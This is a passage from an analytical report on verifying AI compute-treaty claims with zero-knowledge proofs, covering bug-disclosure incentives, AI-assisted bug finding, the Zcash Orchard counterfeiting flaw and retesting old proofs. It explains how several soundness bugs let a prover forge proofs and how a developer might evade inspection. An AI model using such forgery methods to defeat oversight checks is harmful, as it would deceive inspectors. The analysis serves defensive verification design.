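### Rebuilding the circuit in the open

Other researchers soon found a way to check Google's claim without relying on the proof. In April, Aaronson had predicted in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that they might quickly find a similar circuit once they knew one existed. At the start of June, Schrottenloher (2026) published two designs with their code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. One needs 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million Toffoli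 gates. Both use slightly more qubits and fewer gates than Google's circuits.

Craig Gidney, who found the improvement behind Google's circuits, confirmed the match. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he explains that an earlier Google paper had already described a key technique, and that he had not expected the secret to last the year. He now favours open publication, partly because the proof showed that a solution existed, and knowing this can be a large part of solving a problem. A zero-knowledge proof cannot hide the claim it proves. If a developer proved that it had trained a very capable model with little compute, its rivals would learn that this was possible.

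An open circuit also allows much more testing, because anyone can run it on new inputs. For Google's hidden circuits, the public has only the results of the tests that Google ran. In the companion paper *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) ran a repaired contest circuit on 100,000 new inputs and detected no failures, so its error rate is below about 0.003% with 95% confidence.

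Ivezic had praised the proof in April, but the open version convinced him more. He wrote in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that the result had moved from "claimed but unverifiable" to "confirmed and reproducible".

This method works because Google's main claim was that a circuit of a certain size exists. Anyone who builds such a circuit confirms the claim, whether or not Google's original proof was sound. Some claims about AI are similar, such as a claim that a new training method reaches a given test score with half the usual compute. But a compute report under a treaty is about what one developer did. If another laboratory trained an equally capable model within the limit, that would only show that the developer could have complied.

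## Incentives to search for bugs, report them or keep them

Whether an inspectorate learns of a bug depends largely on who finds it and what they can gain from it. Trail of Bits sells security reviews, so it gained more from publishing its forgery of Google's proof than it would have from keeping it secret. A prover that found the same bug under a treaty would have good reason not to report it.

### Who searches and what they gain

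The prover has the most to gain from a secret bug. It also has an innocent reason to study the software closely, because it must run that software to produce its proofs. An inspectorate could not treat such study as a sign of bad intent.

The inspectorate gains from every repair, but the states behind it may have mixed motives if they are provers too. Auditors usually earn their fee whether or not they find anything, though they lose reputation if someone else later finds what they missed. Outside researchers work for bounties, publications or customers.

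Criminals are interested only in bugs that can make them money. If a treaty used the same zkVM as a blockchain, a thief might exploit a bug in it to steal coins, and the theft would alert the inspectorate. The inspectorate would get no such warning about a bug in a circuit that only a treaty uses, such as one that reproduces the rounding of an AI chip.

A bounty can persuade an outsider to report a bug but is unlikely to persuade the prover. RISC Zero's developers paid $50,000 for the report of the missing constraint described earlier. A similar exploit that gave an AI developer an advantage worth 1% of a $100 million training run would be worth $1 million, or 20 times that bounty. A state seeking a military lead might value it far more.

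The prover could also try to buy bugs from outsiders. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, say that malicious buyers are almost always willing to pay more for a bug than the software's maker. A bounty can still work without matching those offers, because the prover has to buy the silence of everyone who finds the bug, while the inspectorate needs only one report. If four people find it independently and each has an 80% chance of selling it, the chance that all four sell is 0.8^4, or 41%, which leaves a 59% chance that someone reports it.

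### What governments do with the bugs they learn of

The US government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to keep a bug secret. The White House explained in 2017 that officials either tell the software's maker, so that it can fix the bug, or temporarily restrict knowledge of it for national security or law enforcement. It said the government kept some bugs secret to preserve some ability to act against "extremely capable actors".

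The main argument for telling the maker about a bug is that someone else could use it against Americans. That argument is weak for software that only a treaty inspectorate runs, since a bug in it would expose hardly any members of the public. It is stronger for a zkVM that also protects billions of dollars on blockchains.

China's rules on network product vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, require a product's maker to report a bug to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. They also forbid people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker. If these rules covered a treaty's proof software, a Chinese supplier would have to report a bug to its own government, perhaps before a fix existed. A Chinese researcher might be unable to tell a foreign inspectorate about the bug unless the inspectorate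 had made the software. The rules give the state a chance to exploit bugs early, but we can't tell from them how often it does so.

From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a bug in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. This would help little with forged proofs, because the manufacturer may never learn of the exploitation, and a prover that finds a bug in someone else's product has no duty under the Act to report it. The Act also exempts products developed exclusively for national security or defence, which might include a treaty's verifier code.

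### How long a bug stays secret

The best evidence on bugs that people keep secret comes from ordinary software. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are bugs with no public repair. The exploits came from a private research group and covered 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart considered the collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

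They had usable dates for 127 of the exploits and estimated an average life of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and a quarter more than 9.5. The group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a usable bug.

Ablon and Bogart also calculated how many of the bugs in a stockpile other people found and disclosed each year. The median was 5.76%, which the report's summary gives as about 5.7%. This is much lower than the average life would suggest. Ablon and Bogart's estimate of that life assumes a constant risk of disclosure, and under that assumption the chance of disclosure within a year is

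1 − e^(−1/6.9) = 13.5%.

Even the longest average life in the confidence interval gives 10.7%. The 5.76% figure is likely lower partly because it comes from a larger set of bugs, including some that later edits had removed and some whose status was unknown. It is also a median of yearly figures that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. An inspectorate should therefore be cautious about using 5.7% as the chance that someone else will find a secret bug.

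Herr and colleagues measured rediscovery differently. They examined 2,679 serious bugs in four software projects and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported:

| Software | Bugs | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

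OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much internet traffic, is the closest of these to a proof system. Its low rate is weak evidence that people rarely rediscover bugs in cryptographic code, because two rediscoveries among 57 bugs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 12%. The project's records also list only one finder for Heartbleed, a bug that two teams discovered within days of each other in 2014. Counting Heartbleed as a rediscovery would raise the rate to about 5%.

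These figures probably miss some rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a bug that has already been fixed, and those who want to exploit a bug don't report it. But the figures also cover only bugs that someone chose to report, which may be easier to find than those a state would keep secret. Herr and colleagues repeat a common view that the US National Security Agency's emphasis on mathematics may lead it to collect an unusual number of cryptographic flaws. If so, an average from web browsers could be a poor guide to how soon others would find those flaws.

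Other estimates of how long exploits last are shorter. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, an exploit seller at Exodus, who put the average shelf life at about one year and the maximum at three. A separate RAND study found that bugs in the longest-lived categories of software lasted about three years on average.

None of these studies covers a proof system, and the results for one could differ in either direction. Defenders sometimes discover an ordinary exploit by catching an attacker using it, but a forged proof may leave nothing to catch. A bug in a zkVM could also last longer because fewer people understand the mathematics. However, zkVM developers change their code often and may remove a bug without noticing it. A treaty that kept the same version for years would lose this protection. All the data also come from before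 AI systems could find such bugs.

The RAND figures are also hard to apply to states. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart measured how often bugs became public, while critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often an adversary finds the same bug and keeps it secret. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has the data to measure that.

### When disclosure pays

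Suppose two states each prove their compliance to the other with the same software, and one of them finds a bug. If it tells the other side, they repair the software and neither can use the bug. Let V be the value to the finder of being able to use it, L the finder's loss if the rival uses it, and b the chance that the rival finds it while the finder keeps it secret. Taking disclosure as zero, secrecy is worth V − bL on average, so disclosure pays when

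bL > V.

At b = 0.057, L must be more than 1/0.057, or about 17.5, times V. The threshold depends heavily on which estimate the state uses:

| Basis for b | b per year | Disclosure pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues, OpenSSL | 3.5% | 28.5V |
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly median | 5.7% | 17.5V |
| Herr and colleagues, all four projects | 12.7% | 7.9V |
| Ablon and Bogart, from the average life | 13.5% | 7.4V |
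| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 4.6V |

These thresholds apply when V and b cover a single year. At the 5.7% annual rate, a state that held the bug for ten years would face a 44% chance of rediscovery (1 − 0.943^10 = 0.44). If V is the value over all ten years, disclosure is the better choice once L exceeds about 2.3V.

A third party might also find the bug and report it. The state that kept it secret would then lose whatever value the bug still had, but its rival could not use the bug either. This risk makes secrecy somewhat less attractive, but it is much less serious for that state than an undetected violation by the rival.

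If the two states see AI as a zero-sum contest, L is about equal to V. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if the finder is almost certain that the rival has the bug or will find it. A state that mainly wants to restrain its rival, and has little wish to exceed the limit itself, has a small V and a large L, so it would disclose even if rediscovery were unlikely.

Secrecy can leave both states worse off. Suppose V is 1 and L is 3. A state that finds a bug then does better by disclosing it if the chance that its rival has found or will find it is above one in three. If that chance is 13.5%, each state that finds the bug keeps it, because the expected value of doing so is 1 − 0.135 × 3, or about 0.6. But if both find the bug and use it, each ends up with 1 − 3 = −2. Either could have avoided this loss by disclosing the bug, and would have done so if it had known that the other had it too.

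Ablon and Bogart make a similar argument about stockpiles. If both sides hold the same bugs, there may be little point in keeping them secret. They suggest that a small overlap favours secrecy, whether the reason for it is that bugs are plentiful or that each one is very hard to find. Repairing one of many bugs provides little protection because another usually exists, and a rival is unlikely to find the same bug if each is very hard to find. The opposing view is that even a small chance of rediscovery is too much if the consequences could be severe.

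A state that held two equally useful exploits would lose little by disclosing one, since it needs only one to cheat. It might gain trust by doing so, but the disclosure would not show that it had no other exploits.

The calculation is different in a one-sided audit, where a regulator checks a developer and proves nothing in return. The developer loses little if someone else uses the bug, unless perhaps the other user is a competitor that has to prove its compliance with the same software. If L is close to zero, so is bL, however likely rediscovery is. The developer would then report the bug only if the bounty plus any legal penalty avoided by reporting exceeded V. The regulator has no use for the bug and gains by repairing it.

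A regulator can at least make it an offence for a developer to conceal a bug it has found. That would not help a treaty partner if the developer's government wanted the bug kept secret.

### AI tools that find soundness bugs

Finding bugs with AI depends on telling real bugs from plausible mistakes. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI in cryptanalysis, argues that the field suits AI agents because a computer can check many attacks immediately. For example, an agent can test a forged proof by running the verifier code itself. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) similarly distinguishes complete attacks, which anyone can check by running the code, from subtler results, which often still need human experts.

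zkSecurity has tested how far this goes. Chaliasos, Pham and the False Witness team (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 1*, ran language models on CIRCL, an experimental cryptography library from the company Cloudflare. They tried a simple prompt first and then added instructions written by the firm's experts. They also used zkao, an AI auditor that the firm is developing. They reported seven real bugs, all of which Cloudflare has fixed.

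Two of the seven bugs broke the soundness of a small zero-knowledge proof that two numbers share the same secret exponent. In one, the prover could choose the proof's security parameter, which the verifier should control. The AI tools rated both bugs high severity, while Cloudflare rated them low. The two ratings agreed on only two of the seven bugs, and people had to confirm that each bug was real. One of the seven duplicated an earlier report, which is an example of rediscovery, but seven bugs are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

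Finding bugs in a zkVM was harder. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes scans of OpenVM with Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, and then with their successors, all from early 2026. The models labelled several findings as critical or high severity, but none was exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham think the main problem was that the parts of a zkVM depend heavily on each other. Two modules can each be secure but insecure together, so an agent that examines one folder at a time will miss the bug.

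They then ran zkao, which incorporates methods from the firm's human auditors. After more than nine and a half hours, it returned many findings, and a quick review found a critical bug among them. The bug was in a library that guest programs use to check pairings, which are elliptic curve operations that Groth16 proofs and some digital signatures rely on.

A pairing check first calculates a number f and then raises it to a very large power h. The check passes if f^h = 1. That last step is expensive, so the library used a shortcut in which the prover supplies two extra numbers, c and s. In simplified form, the program checks that

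f · s = c^r,

where r is a fixed number. Raising c^r to the power h always gives 1. The same is true of s, provided that s comes from a certain smaller set of numbers, so in that case the equation shows that f^h = 1 as well. The library did not check that s belonged to the smaller set. A cheating prover could therefore choose c = 1 and s = 1/f, which satisfies the equation for any f.

The mistake resembles the unchecked remainder in the block counter. It let a prover forge any pairing check, but it affected only guest programs that used this library, not OpenVM's proof system as a whole. The developers fixed it in version 1.6.0. A treaty's checking program could have the same kind of bug if it used a library like this to verify signatures or combine proofs.

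*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how auditors at Trail of Bits used AI to prepare for a review of Miden, a new zkVM with its own programming language and almost no tools for examining it. During the six months before the review, AI agents built an automatic analyser, a code navigator, and a translator that turns Miden's low-level code into a more readable form. The translator alone took over 100 AI-generated changes. Claude wrote most of the code and Codex reviewed it.

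These tools helped the auditors find an input from the prover that the code did not check. A cheating prover could have used it to forge signatures and steal users' funds. The agents also built a model of the zkVM in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and produced 95 proofs that parts of Miden's core library work correctly. Such a proof gives more assurance than a failed search for bugs, because it rules out every error that would contradict the theorem. People still have to confirm that the theorem states the right requirement and that the model matches the real system.

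AI can also search many programs at once. *Chai* (2026) combines AI agents with differential testing, which gives the same input to several programs that should behave identically. Any disagreement points to a bug. It produced over 100 findings in 47 libraries that handle digital certificates and login tokens. One was a critical flaw in wolfSSL, which runs on billions of devices. The maintainers fixed it within hours. The paper argues that such tools shift the economics of auditing towards defenders. But the method needs several independent implementations to compare, and a treaty's floating-point circuits might have only one.

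### When the prover has the better model

Cheap bug searches help the inspectorate if everyone can run them. Outside researchers can recheck old code with each new model, which may find a bug that years of human review missed. This raises b, so a state with a secret bug has more reason to disclose it before others find it.

The prover can use the same tools, however, and it has an easier task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, note that an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender must find and fix them all. Suppose a proof system contains three useful bugs. The prover finds each with probability a, and others find and report each with probability d. If these searches are independent, the chance that the prover holds at least one unreported bug is

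1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^3.

| Prover finds a given bug | Others find and report it | Prover holds an unreported bug |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 25% |
| 30% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 30% | 95% |

If both sides improve equally, the danger rises slightly before it falls. When each side finds 50% of the bugs, the prover finds many more than it did before, and the others still miss half. The danger falls substantially only when the others find nearly all the bugs. If both sides used the same public model, they would also tend to find the same bugs, so the prover would have fewer secret bugs than the table shows. The danger is greatest in the last row, where the prover has a much better model than everyone else.

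That could easily happen in an inspection of a leading AI developer, which can use its strongest models before outsiders can. A lead of a few months might be enough, because the exploit only has to work until the inspectorate accepts the developer's report, even if a public model finds the same bug soon afterwards.

Recent results show that a strong model can quickly find weaknesses that experts have missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One substantially weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. HAWK had passed two rounds of review by the US standards agency NIST over two years. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*,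 the model found the HAWK weakness in 60 hours of partly autonomous work. Neither attack affected a system in use.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced more serious findings in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

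The statement shows that developers with unreleased models can learn of cryptographic weaknesses before the public does, and that their own government may be the first to hear of them. It names no algorithm, so it shows nothing about the soundness of any proof system, and it doesn't mention BN254, the curve that the Ethereum Foundation warned about a day later. It also doesn't say whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, so it can't serve as an example of rediscovery.

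The companies did not keep the discovery entirely secret. Based on the disclosure inequality, one reason may be that they depend on the affected cryptography themselves, so an attack by someone else could seriously harm them. They now plan to replace it in their own systems by the first half of 2027. A developer that found a bug in a treaty's verifier code would not face the same danger, because the code would protect the inspectorate and not the developer's own systems.

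Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This makes the models less useful to criminals, but it may also hinder researchers who want to find and report bugs. According to *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, closed AI systems already refuse to help with a good deal of legitimate academic work on cryptanalysis. Outside researchers can't remove the safeguards, but a developer under inspection could remove them for its own staff.

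## Whether a past forgery can be detected

An inspectorate that learns of a soundness bug can repair its software, but it must also decide whether to trust the proofs it has already accepted. Users of the private cryptocurrency Zcash faced this problem in June 2026, after a bug was discovered in Orchard, the pool that held most of Zcash's private coins.

Shielded Labs, a non-profit developer, had hired the security researcher Taylor Hornby in April to look for bugs of this kind. Hornby used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to review the Orchard circuit and found the bug on 29 May, the day after the model's release. The bug had been there since Orchard opened in May 2022. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, report that Hornby wrote a complete exploit, which created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. Developers closed the hole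 within days, but nobody could tell whether someone else had used it in the previous four years.

### One note, many serial numbers

Orchard stores value in private records called notes. Outsiders can't see which note a transaction spends, so the network can't mark that note as spent. Instead, the spender publishes a nullifier, a number computed from the note and one of the owner's secret keys, and the network rejects any nullifier that has been used before. The correct key gives only one nullifier for each note.

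The circuit therefore has to check that the spender used the correct key. In simplified form, the secret keys determine a number k, and the owner's address contains two points on an elliptic curve, g and p, with p = k · g. The circuit multiplies g by k and compares the result with p. A wrong key leads to a wrong k, so the comparison should fail.

According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the circuit did not check that the point it multiplied was the correct one, g. The programmers had called a function that fills in a value without constraining it. A separate constraint kept the point the same throughout the main part of the multiplication, but did not require it to be g. A cheating spender could pick any wrong k and solve for a point b, used in place of g, that made k · b equal p.

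The forgery can be illustrated with whole numbers that wrap around at 11 in place of the curve. Let g = 2 and k = 4, so p = k × g = 8. If the spender enters a wrong k of 3, the result is 3 × 2 = 6, and a correct circuit rejects it because it doesn't equal p. But if the spender can replace g with another number b, it can enter b = 10, because 3 × 10 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11. For k = 5, it can enter b = 6, which also gives 30. Each wrong key produces a new nullifier, so the spender can spend the same note as often as it likes. The spender finds b by dividing p by the wrong key, which is just as practical on a real curve.

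The forgery leaves no trace on the blockchain. The cheater only has to enter chosen private values, and a nullifier from a wrong key looks as random as one from the correct key. A forged transaction creates ordinary new notes, which their owner can later spend with a valid proof. The repaired circuit therefore stops new counterfeiting but still accepts any counterfeit notes that already exist.

### The turnstile

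Wilcox and colleagues describe the possible counterfeiting as unlimited, which is correct for coins inside Orchard. The advisory is also correct that the total supply of Zcash could not have been inflated without limit.

Amounts inside the pool are secret, but any amount that enters or leaves it is public. The network keeps a running total and rejects any withdrawal that would take it below zero, a rule Zcash developers call the turnstile. Suppose honest users have deposited 100 coins and a counterfeiter creates a million more inside the pool. The counterfeiter can withdraw at most 100. If they withdraw 60, the public total falls to 40, so honest users still hold notes for 100 coins but can withdraw only 40.

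ZODL, the development team that led the repair, says in *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* that genuine coins can migrate while counterfeits would remain stranded. The turnstile can't guarantee this, because it counts amounts and can't tell genuine coins from counterfeit ones. Galaxy Research more accurately says that whoever leaves last bears any shortfall.

The turnstile works even when the circuit is unsound, because it only adds and subtracts public numbers. It does not protect against theft, which changes who owns the coins but not how many there are. According to the advisory, this might have made theft more attractive than counterfeiting. The same bug let an attacker who knew the contents of someone else's note authorise a payment from it. The attacker could have learned those contents from the owner's viewing key, for instance by breaking into a software wallet linked to a more secure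 device. The victim would eventually find the coins gone, but couldn't be sure that the thief had used the bug instead of stealing the spending key.

On 28 July 2026, Zcash opened a new pool called Ironwood and closed Orchard to new deposits. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) reported that Ironwood held about 40,000 ZEC (Zcash's coin) on the first day. According to Galaxy Research, Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC when it closed, worth about $1.7 billion at that day's price. By 30 July, Ironwood held about 410,000 ZEC and Orchard about 3.29 million.

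Closing Orchard matters because a counterfeiter could previously have spent false coins inside it without reaching the turnstile. ZODL says Orchard can no longer receive payments. The Zcash Foundation's software documentation page *orchard_value_balance_non_negative* says holders can still rearrange existing notes there as long as no net value enters.

Zooko Wilcox, Zcash's founder, separates whether anyone ever made counterfeits from whether the current supply is correct. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* reports that he gave priority to the current supply, which users could verify from Ironwood's first block. That may be enough for a currency but not for a treaty, because a developer that has already trained a model behind a forged proof still has the model, even if its future activity is limited.

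The migration may not show whether anyone used the flaw either. Galaxy Research argues that it would prove nobody had if Orchard empties without anyone trying to withdraw excess coins. But theft would not create an excess, and neither would counterfeiting on a small enough scale. In *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?*, ZODL expects that migration will never reach 100%, because some users have probably lost their keys. If honest users have lost 50,000 coins, a counterfeiter could withdraw 50,000 and everyone else could still leave. A completely empty pool would be suspicious, because somebody would have withdrawn coins whose owners could no longer spend them.

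### Whether anyone used the Orchard bug

Wilcox and colleagues think earlier exploitation was unlikely because the bug had escaped years of scrutiny by many of the world's best cryptographers. The bug was evidently hard to find, but an attacker who found it would have kept quiet, so the public record would look the same either way. Wilcox and colleagues also stress Hornby's skill and tools. Yet Hornby found the bug a day after the release of a new model, and another skilled team could have found it earlier with more time. The quick repair limited the danger after 29 May but is not evidence about whether anyone exploited the bug in the previous four years.

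Public coin flows provide better evidence. Bitquery's *A Bug Could Have Printed Unlimited Zcash For Four Years. Did Anyone?* found no sign of a large theft. Private pools held close to a record amount of ZEC, and Orchard gained about 11,000 ZEC between the release of Opus 4.8 and the emergency shutdown. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, focuses on those few days because it thinks the bug was too hard to find before then, but whether anyone found it earlier is part of the question. It also cites the correct total supply as reassuring, although the turnstile would have kept that total correct even if someone had exploited the bug.

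Bitquery acknowledges that its method could have missed a thief who withdrew 50,000 to 100,000 ZEC over several days. Flows normally vary by about 25,000 ZEC a day, and movements of 200,000 in a single day are routine. The stolen ZEC would have been worth $31 million to $63 million at the price of about $629 just before the disclosure.

The security expert Bruce Schneier concludes in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026) that there is no way of knowing whether anyone exploited the bug. Although this can't be proven either way, large-scale counterfeiting looks unlikely, because someone able to create unlimited coins had a strong incentive to cash in many of them, and the public totals would have shown it. A state that forges a compute report already has the model and has nothing to cash in, so no later transaction would expose the forgery publicly.

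### What an archive of old proofs can reveal

An inspectorate could keep every proof it accepts and test them again after a repair. This takes little space. At 200 kilobytes each, the roughly 10,600 proofs in the cheaper plan for a $100 million training run would occupy about 2 gigabytes. Whether it helps depends on the bug:

| Type of fault | Example | What a retest of old proofs shows |
|---|---|---|
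| Missing check on a public value | a prover could choose the security parameter in Cloudflare's library | forged proofs fail and honest ones pass |
| Missing constraint on private values | Orchard, or the block counter | no difference between forged and honest proofs |
| Value left out of the hash | the six systems that OtterSec examined | nearly all old proofs fail, including honest ones |
| Mistake in the guest program | Google's quantum circuit counter | no difference between forged and honest proofs |
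| Broken mathematics | a practical attack on the curve BN254 | proofs may still pass but are no longer evidence |

A retest works best if the missing check concerns something in the proof file or the public claim. In the Cloudflare case, for example, the inspectorate could look for parameters that were too low. The verifier would have to keep the complete messages and public inputs, because a record showing only that a proof passed could not be retested.

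If the missing constraint concerns private values, the old file does not contain the values the inspectorate needs to check that constraint. Repairing the circuit also changes the verification key, as it did for Orchard, so the inspectorate can't use the new key to check old proofs. It can still check them with the old key, but both honest and forged proofs will pass.

If the bug was a value missing from the hash, adding that value changes the questions the prover must answer. The answers in old proofs then no longer match, so even honest proofs fail the corrected check. An inspectorate that treated these failures as evidence of cheating would accuse every party that had submitted a proof.

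### Physical totals for AI training

Zcash could limit the damage because it had a total that did not depend on the broken circuit. Blockstream's *What the Zcash Orchard Bug Reveals About Verifiable Supply* recommends designs that hide individual amounts but keep a public check that everything balances. Blockstream develops such a system, called Liquid, and competes with Zcash. Liquid's check adds up encrypted amounts, and the company concedes that a mistake in that code could also allow undetectable inflation. For AI, a second total calculated inside the same zkVM would have the same weakness. The inspectorate needs a quantity it can measure without the proof system, such as chips, electricity or network traffic.

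The number of chips puts a rough upper limit on compute. If each of the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 30 to 50% of that during training, together they would perform between 2.8 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 operations in 67 days. The declared total, 3.8 × 10^25, falls inside that range, but many false totals would too. A developer that achieved 50% and claimed 30% could hide an overrun of two-thirds, but to hide a doubling it would have to claim 25% or less, which is below the assumed range.

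An inventory of a whole country's chips also can't show whether they were used for one large run or several smaller ones. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for a dozen runs of 10^26 operations or one run of more than 10^27. Small counting errors matter too, because if inspectors overlook 1% of those chips, the missing 1,000 can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, which is more than the EU's threshold.

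Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large reprocessing plants. An uncertainty of 1% at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year is 80 kilograms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms as the rough amount needed for one bomb. Inspectors therefore use cameras, seals and samples as well as the accounts.

Electricity use is easy to meter but hard to convert into a count of computing operations. Including servers and cooling, a chip of this kind draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the Llama run would need about 23 megawatts, which is less than 5% of demand at a 500-megawatt site. If demand varies unpredictably by 25 megawatts from day to day, one day's reading would reveal little. But the random error in a 67-day average would be 25/√67, or about 3 megawatts, so the extra 23 megawatts would stand out.

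Averaging does not remove a constant error. If the inspectorate believes that the site's honest work needs 25 megawatts more than it does, the hidden run can use that power every day without being noticed. The developer can encourage this error because it knows how efficient its machines are, and the inspectorate may have to rely on its figures. Chips can also perform about twice as many operations for similar power by using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, so the compute total would be uncertain even with a perfect power meter.

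The taps on the network cables can count training steps exactly, but the size of each step is harder to establish. In a common arrangement, servers exchange one number per weight at every step. At two bytes per number, Llama's 405 billion weights produce about 810 gigabytes. A developer that compressed each number to one byte would appear to be training a model with half as many weights. The inspectorate would need to know the message format to correct for this.

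These measurements are therefore much less precise than the turnstile, which is exact to the smallest fraction of a coin. They would probably expose a run ten times over the limit and perhaps one at twice the limit, but not a 20% overrun. They are still useful because they limit how large an overrun a developer can hide with a forged proof. To hide a run at twice the limit, the developer would have to make the chip records, electricity use and traffic all agree with the proof.

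Other claims can't be checked against a physical total. A model that fails a test of dangerous abilities uses about as much electricity as one that passes. Including forbidden documents in a training set makes almost no difference to chip or network use, and a short phase of reinforcement learning can be indistinguishable from ordinary use. For these claims, the only direct evidence is the private data.

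### Keeping the witness and proving again

A treaty could require the prover to keep that private data and to produce a new proof of every old claim whenever engineers repair the proof system. Suppose a developer used the missing constraint in the block counter to pass off 1,000 units as three blocks. Its original commitment fixes the total at 1,000. Once the circuit requires a remainder below 100, no values can satisfy it for that total and three blocks, so the developer cannot produce the new proof. An honest developer can produce one by running the new software on the old data.

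Zcash could not do this because its users had no duty to keep their private inputs, and nobody knew whom to ask about a given transaction. A treaty has a named prover and a commitment made at the time. The method works as long as the commitment's hash function remains secure, even if the proof system built on it fails completely.

Retention makes a bug risky for the forger long after the inspection. At the 5.7% yearly rate of discovery used earlier, a forger whose data must be kept for ten years faces a 44% chance that the inspectorate will demand a proof it cannot produce. The result varies with the length of retention and the assumed rate of discovery:

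| Chance of discovery per year | Kept for 5 years | Kept for 10 years | Kept for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 16% | 30% | 51% |
| 5.7% | 25% | 44% | 69% |
| 13.5% | 52% | 77% | 95% |

All of these exceed the 10% needed for deterrence in the earlier example, where the penalty was nine times the gain. But a penalty that comes years later may deter a government less. If leaders value each year's consequences at 90% of the previous year's, the 44% chance of discovery deters as much as a 27% chance of immediate discovery. A state that expects a decisive advantage within two years might ignore the penalty altogether, because the chance of discovery in that time is only 11% and the penalty may no longer matter afterward.

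The inspectorate should also demand new proofs after routine updates, because programmers sometimes remove a bug without noticing it. A forger can't easily prepare for this, since it would have to hope that every future version contains either the same bug or another one that supports the same lie.

The cost depends on how much the developer has to prove again. Repeating the $326,000 set of proofs after each of ten repairs would cost about $3.3 million, or 3.3% of the budget for a $100 million run. Repeating 1,000 complete step proofs ten times would cost $140 million, more than the training itself. Large violations take far fewer proofs to detect. If a developer trained a wider model than it declared, every step is false, and one complete proof for about $14,000 would expose it. But if only 1% of steps are false, ten such proofs would have less than a 10% chance of finding one.

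If the inspectorate could retain only one kind of witness, it should probably choose the one for test scores. Test scores cannot be checked against a physical total, and the developer needs to keep only the final weights, the test and its settings. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B are about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk.

Training records are much larger. The weights at 1,000 steps would take 810 terabytes, and replaying the steps between them would require more data. For an exact replay, the developer would also need working chips of the same model ten years later, or software that imitates them perfectly. A simpler rule is to keep everything needed to prove the steps that the inspectorate originally sampled. The forger would know which steps these were but could not repair the false ones, because it had already committed to them.

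### Lost records and secrets

A forger asked for a new proof can plausibly claim that the data no longer exist, because disks fail, companies close and buildings burn down. When challenges came soon after training, the inspectorate could treat any missing record as a failure. After ten years, that rule might punish honest parties too.

Suppose 2.5% of parties have forged a proof and would claim to have lost their data, while 5% of honest parties really have lost theirs. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a party with missing data is a forger is

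0.025 / (0.025 + 0.975 × 0.05) = 34%.

That justifies an investigation but not a finding of guilt. If the treaty requires three copies in different places, and each has an independent 5% chance of loss, an honest party loses all three with probability 0.05^3, about 1 in 8,000. The same calculation then gives 99.5%. The copies have to be independent, because otherwise one fire, one lost encryption key or one faulty backup program could destroy all three.

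One copy could sit in a sealed room that neither side can enter alone. The developer would encrypt the data and keep the key, and the inspectorate would record a hash of the encrypted files. The developer could then no longer claim that a disk had failed, but it could still claim to have lost the key. To prevent that excuse, it could split the key among five of its offices so that any three could restore it.

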